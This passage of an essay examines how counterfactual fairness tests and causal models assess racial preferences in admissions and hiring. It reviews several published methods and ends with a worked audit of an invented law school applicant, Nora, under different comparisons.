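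Bans on preferences also have drawbacks. A court struck down the University of Texas law school's programme in 1996. The school enrolled four Black students in 1997, after admitting 31 the year before, according to The New York Review of Books. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because not everyone admitted enrols. But some students who would have gone to Texas presumably went elsewhere or gave up law, and we would need to know how they fared to judge the ban.

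### Whether official categories entrench race

William Bennett and Terry Eastland argued in 1979 that counting people by race can never lead to a society in which race does not matter. Justice Blackmun had argued the opposite in the Bakke case. He thought we should judge racial preferences by how quickly they move us towards such a society.

Bennett and Eastland's conclusion is not a point of logic, though they treated it as close to one. A doctor may break a badly set bone so that it can heal straight. Their worry is more convincing as a prediction, because forms, quotas and contracting rules may lead people to think of themselves as members of racial groups, and those who benefit from the categories may resist abolishing them.

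This prediction makes most sense if race is socially constructed. If race is biological, government forms could make people pay more attention to it, but they could not create races. Opponents of affirmative action therefore strengthen the argument by accepting social constructivism.

A supporter can accept the same theory and predict the opposite. If separate neighbourhoods, schools and jobs do more than official forms to keep races distinct, a programme that brings people together may weaken racial divisions even though it records everyone's race. Neither prediction follows from the claim that society makes races. Comparing how friendships, marriages and attitudes change in places with and without such programmes would be a better guide, although those places also differ in many other ways.

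### Three claims about harm

Kasirzadeh and Smart ask whether a view of race might harm some affirmative action plans. That could mean that a counterfactual test mislabels a just programme, makes a contested moral view look like neutral measurement, or changes policy for the worse. These claims need different evidence, and opponents of affirmative action can accept some of them.

An attribute-flip test mislabels a programme only if "discrimination" implies a wrong and the programme is just. A critic who says the test mislabels a programme therefore has to defend the programme, with an argument like Sher's or Anderson's. Someone who thinks every racial preference is unjust will reject the criticism. But an opponent of racial preferences who follows Justice Douglas could accept it when an office adds exactly 2 points to correct for a biased exam, because the office is trying to measure everyone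 accurately and still fails the attribute-flip test.

A reader who sees only a score may take it as neutral and not notice which baseline it assumes. This complaint does not depend on whether affirmative action is right. In *Affirmative Action After SFFA*, Feingold (2023) similarly complains that the Supreme Court's opinion reads as if "race is irrelevant to admissions until the moment affirmative action arrives".

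Opponents of affirmative action also have reason to make this complaint, because a total-effect test rests on the view that institutions should make up for earlier disadvantage, as does the affirmative action benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues state their values openly, and any analyst who does so has largely answered the complaint, whichever baseline they prefer.

Whether these tests change policy is a factual question, and so far there is little evidence that they do. To show that a test changed a policy, we would need to know what the institution would have done without it. Internal records of a company dropping a programme after a failed audit would be good evidence. Opponents of affirmative action could accept that evidence but would call the result an improvement, so the claim that the test did harm still needs a moral argument for the programme.

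A test could also prevent a programme from starting, which would be harder to detect. Canada's constitution allows governments to favour disadvantaged groups. Suppose the law also allows a Canadian employer to do this in hiring, and the employer wants to. If the vendor of its screening software has removed the model's response to race to pass flip tests, the software may be unable to carry out the policy. No audit would record the cancelled programme, and the employer might never learn that the vendor had chosen a baseline for it.

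## Choosing an analysis that can assess a remedial programme

An auditor who assesses a plus in admissions may have to answer several different questions, and no method answers them all. A rejected applicant wants to know whether they lost the place because of their race. The university may want to know whether the plus makes up for earlier disadvantage, or whether the same money would do more good in local schools. The auditor also needs to know where a method requires a moral choice, as most do.

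### Predicting what resources would do

An auditor can avoid hypothetically changing anyone's race. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) uses race only to sort people into groups, so the auditor does not have to say what race is or whether it can be a cause. The auditor measures a gap between the groups, picks something that might narrow it, such as school funding, and estimates how changing that would affect each group. A computer then searches for the best way to spend a fixed budget.

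Bynum and colleagues' example covers 490 public schools in New York City. An imaginary programme pays for calculus teachers at 100 of them, in the hope that more students will take college entrance exams. About 25 percent of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students were taking these exams, compared with 40 percent of Asian students. Bynum and colleagues measured inequality by adding up the gaps between all seven racial groups in the data.

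| Aim in choosing the 100 schools | Inequality | Change in exam-taking among all students |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1.429 | none |
| Narrow the gaps | 1.386 | +0.66% |
| Narrow the gaps without lowering any group's rate | 1.394 | +0.85% |
| Raise the total, with a limit on racial advantage | 1.435 | +0.95% |

The last row comes from an earlier method by Kusner, Loftus and others, which limits how much a school can benefit from its racial make-up. The analyst therefore has to imagine each school with a different racial mix. This method raised exam-taking the most but slightly widened the gaps.

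Even the best plan reduced inequality by only 3 percent. Without the rule against lowering any group's rate, the best plan also cut exam-taking among students of two or more races by 1.35 percent. Hiring calculus teachers seems unlikely to discourage these students from taking the exam, so the drop may come from a poorly fitting model. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the model and leave a full check to later work.

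Supporters and opponents of racial preferences could both use this method to compare ways to spend money on schools. But it cannot detect ordinary discrimination against an individual. If a principal kept Black students out of the calculus class, the data would show a low rate of exam-taking but not the reason.

The choice of groups can also change the result. When Bynum and colleagues divided students by sex as well as race, the computer selected a noticeably different set of schools. An analyst must also decide whether the aim is equal rates or a minimum rate for every group, and a programme can achieve one without the other.

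### Adjusting the person used for comparison

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, treat the choice between an attribute-flip test and a total-effect test as a choice of comparator. In their example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, a mother, because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 and is refused, but if motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, her proper comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 and gets tenure.

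They tried both kinds of comparison on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, with an invented admissions rule based only on grades and exam scores. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate among the 50 most similar non-white applicants with the rate among 50 white applicants. The method flagged 61 possible cases of discrimination when the white applicants resembled the applicant as she was, and 337, nearly 10 percent of non-white applicants, when they resembled an estimate of her as a white applicant. For sex, the same change raised the count only from 229 to 253.

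A rule that ignores race cannot treat two people with identical marks differently, so the 61 cases must come from imperfect matches, in which the white applicants had slightly different marks. The number of cases grew from 40 with 25 neighbours to 108 with 500, as we would expect if looser matching were the cause. An auditor should therefore check how close the matches are before calling such a case discrimination.

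If the causal diagram is right, the 337 cases show roughly how many people a plus would have to reach. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept that the estimated white versions can't be checked against an agreed picture of how the world should be, because there isn't one. They say only that testers should be able to choose the adjusted comparator, not that it is better.

An opponent of the adjustment can point out that Vincent actually wrote 18 papers, and that the university is hiring someone to do research. The method does not resolve this objection, because it leaves open whether an institution should judge people by what they have done or by what they would have done.

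### Diagrams of what race consists of

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) proposes an alternative to the standard comparison but does not develop it far. Álvarez and Ruggieri are therefore a little unfair when they complain that Kohler-Hausmann criticises the comparison without offering an alternative.

Anyone who uses a causal diagram assumes modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that an analyst can change without altering the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is wrong for social categories, because many supposed effects of sex or race are part of what sex or race is.

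Suppose, for example, that a diagram has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. The diagram implies that an analyst could replace Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic and leave Catholicism otherwise unchanged. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so replacing it would change the category.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but it is not the kind of wrong that worries us about sex discrimination. It would be that kind of wrong if society treated people with attached earlobes as a type, for instance by steering them away from mathematics.

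They therefore suggest drawing constitutive diagrams, which show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. The analyst would then ask how the category's meaning would change if some of those practices changed. For a plus in admissions, the analyst might ask whether admitting more Black students would weaken the association between being Black and being shut out of the professions. This approach fits Elizabeth Anderson's case for integration well.

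But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not draw such a diagram for race or sex, and they do not explain how to settle disputes about what belongs in one. They also say the analyst still needs a moral theory of which treatment is wrong. And a rejected applicant could not use a diagram of what race consists of to find out whether this particular office turned her down for being Black.

Their objection to modularity is strongest when the counterfactual changes a whole society. They accept that we can tell a decision-maker about one Catholic who rejects papal infallibility without changing what Catholicism is. Likewise, we can change one applicant's race without changing what race means. It is harder to imagine that nobody had ever suffered racism. On Haslanger's definition, a society without a racial hierarchy has no races, so it is unclear what it would mean for Maya still to be Black there.

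Where an analyst draws the boundary between race and its effects can also change how much discrimination they find. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) imagines two analysts who agree that a racially divided labour market affects wages. One draws a worker's position in that market as a separate point in the causal diagram, and the other does not. The first will find a smaller direct effect of race, and therefore less discrimination if discrimination is defined as the direct effect. Because they agree on the facts, more data would not settle the difference. Each could report the result with and without that point.

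### Race as a summary of other traits

Mossé and colleagues want to keep causal tests without giving up constructivism, so they use two models of the same situation. One contains detailed traits, such as ancestry, name, education and family history, and the other contains only race and the outcome. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of traits count as which race. Race and education never appear in the same model, so nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed.

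Mossé and colleagues explain the idea with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can say the bird pecks because an object is crimson or because it is red. "Red" is a good summary because changing any shade of red to any shade of blue has the same effect on the bird. Similarly, race is a good summary if different ways of changing someone's race have roughly the same effect on how people treat them. They call this condition causal consistency.

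A résumé experiment might come close to meeting it. Changing the applicant's name from "Greg" to "Jamal" or their university from "Harvard" to "Howard" suggests that the applicant is Black, and we can measure whether employers respond to both changes in the same way.

A plus in admissions can fail the condition badly. The office rejects Maya if only her race changes but admits her if her schooling changes too, and a constructivist could regard either change as a way of making her white. The framework shows that a single figure for "the effect of race" would therefore be misleading. It does not determine which change the auditor should test, and Mossé and colleagues say that this choice is partly moral.

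Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that people often confuse. Suppose Oona may not watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could watch it if society had different norms for children. Similarly, we can imagine Maya as white, or imagine her without the injustice. They do not say which question matters for discrimination.

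### Starting from stated goals

A university can instead state its goals and predict which policy would achieve them. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) does this for a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. The study groups applicants by income, type of school and sex, not race. The university wants both good first-year grades and similar admission rates across groups, so it has to state how much expected performance it would give up to narrow the gap in admission rates.

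The study compares three policies for the university: changing the weights of grades and test scores, adding a bonus for applicants from a disadvantaged group, and reserving a share of places for them. Bonuses based on income or school type almost eliminated the gap in admission rates with little loss of expected performance. Changing the weights, which treats applicants with the same marks alike, worked less well.

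The study also proves that bonuses and quotas are equivalent for a given pool of applicants, since for any bonus there is a quota that admits the same people. They can differ when the pool changes. If more strong applicants from poor families apply next year, the same bonus will admit more of them, while the same quota will not. American law allowed a plus for race but prohibited quotas for 45 years, and this distinction can matter even to someone who cares only about who gets in.

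The predictions about performance are less certain. The university has first-year grades only for students it admitted, so it has to guess how applicants with lower scores would do. The study argues that a model based on admitted students remains valid under other policies, because admission depended on scores that the model includes. That addresses one source of bias, but the relationship between scores and grades could still differ below the old cutoff.

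This method doesn't require anyone to hypothetically change an applicant's race or estimate how much discrimination harmed them. The moral choice is how much weight to give to narrowing the gap, as it was for the college in Nilforoshan and colleagues' model. An opponent of preferences can set the weight to zero, but someone who thinks preferences violate a right will object to any such trade-off. The method also cannot show whether an officer marked down a particular applicant out of prejudice.

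### An audit of one plus

Kasirzadeh and Smart illustrate the ten questions in their table but do not answer them for a real programme. An auditor could do so for an invented law school that used Álvarez and Ruggieri's admissions rule and, before 2023, added a plus for race. The rule is

score = 0.6 × undergraduate grades + 0.4 × entrance exam,

with a cutoff of 20.8. Grades go up to 4 and the exam up to 48, so the exam matters far more than the weights suggest. The school added 2 points for every non-white applicant to make up for unequal schooling. Nora, who is Latina, had grades of 3.6 and an exam score of 42. Her score was 18.96, and the plus raised it to 20.96, so she got in.

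In Álvarez and Ruggieri's model, being non-white lowers grades by 0.22 and the exam score by 4.64. Under this rule, that lowers an applicant's total by 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64, or about 1.99 points. The auditor tests whether the school would also have admitted Nora if she had been white and had not lost those points. The auditor might answer as follows.

1. *What are the social categories?* The school's records divide applicants into white and non-white. It counts Nora as non-white because she described herself as Latina.
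2. *Which view of race does the auditor adopt, and why?* Race is a social position that affects people's schooling. The school defends the plus as a correction for unequal schooling, and a view of race that left schooling out could not test that claim.
3. *Whom did the auditor consult?* The auditor spoke to researchers who study school segregation, to admissions staff, and to applicants who supported and opposed the plus. They disagreed about how much of the gap in exam scores is due to race.
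4. *Does the auditor use similar possible worlds or a causal model?* The auditor uses a causal model, because other people can see its assumptions and change them.
5. *Would the other approach give a different answer?* Probably. David Lewis recommended choosing worlds that match actual history as far as possible. That suggests changing Nora's race just before she applied, in which case she keeps her marks and the school rejects her.
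6. *What makes the imagined Nora similar to the real one?* She is the same sex, and her marks are as far above or below what the model predicts for her group. Her race, grades and exam score change. The auditor also keeps the admissions rule and the cutoff as they were.
7. *Are these criteria socially warranted?* The distance from the prediction stands for talent and effort, which the school wants to reward. The cutoff stays fixed because one applicant barely affects it. An opponent could reasonably hold grades and exam scores fixed too, since the school has to teach the student who actually applied.
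8. *What does the model leave out by turning race into a variable?* It puts Latina, Black and Asian applicants into one group. The loss of 1.99 points is an average for all of them, and Latina applicants may have lost more or less.
9. *How does race work in the world, and does this conflict with the counterfactual?* Unequal schooling may be part of what race is, rather than an effect of it. That is a tolerable problem when only one applicant's race changes. The auditor would not use this model to describe a society without segregation.
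10. *Could the chosen view of race harm efforts against racial injustice?* If the auditor reported only what happens when race alone changes, the plus would look arbitrary. If the auditor reported only the adjusted comparison, rejected white applicants might not learn that race had decided their cases. The auditor therefore reports both.

The table adds two comparisons. In one, half of the 1.99 points comes from low family income, which the auditor treats as a separate cause rather than an effect of race. In the other, Nora is still Latina but lives in a world without the injustice, and half a point of the gap comes from an advantage the injustice gave white applicants.

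| What changes | Nora's score without the plus | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Race only | 18.96 | reject |
| Race and its estimated effect on marks | 20.95 | admit |
| Race and half of that effect | 19.95 | reject |
| The injustice, but not race | 20.45 | reject |

Since the school actually admitted Nora, its decision passes only the comparison in the second row. The verdict for a white applicant can also depend on the comparison. Suppose Tom scored 19.5 and the school rejected him. If only his race changed, he would get the plus and reach 21.5, and the school would admit him. If his marks also fell by 1.99 points, he would reach only 19.51 and the school would still reject him.

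The auditor can be confident that the plus decided Nora's case given her actual marks. It is less certain that the plus did more than restore what she had lost. The adjusted comparison favours the school only if she lost at least 1.84 points because of her race, and the estimate of 1.99 is barely above that. Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions do not cover how far an estimate could be wrong before the verdict changes, so an auditor should ask that too.
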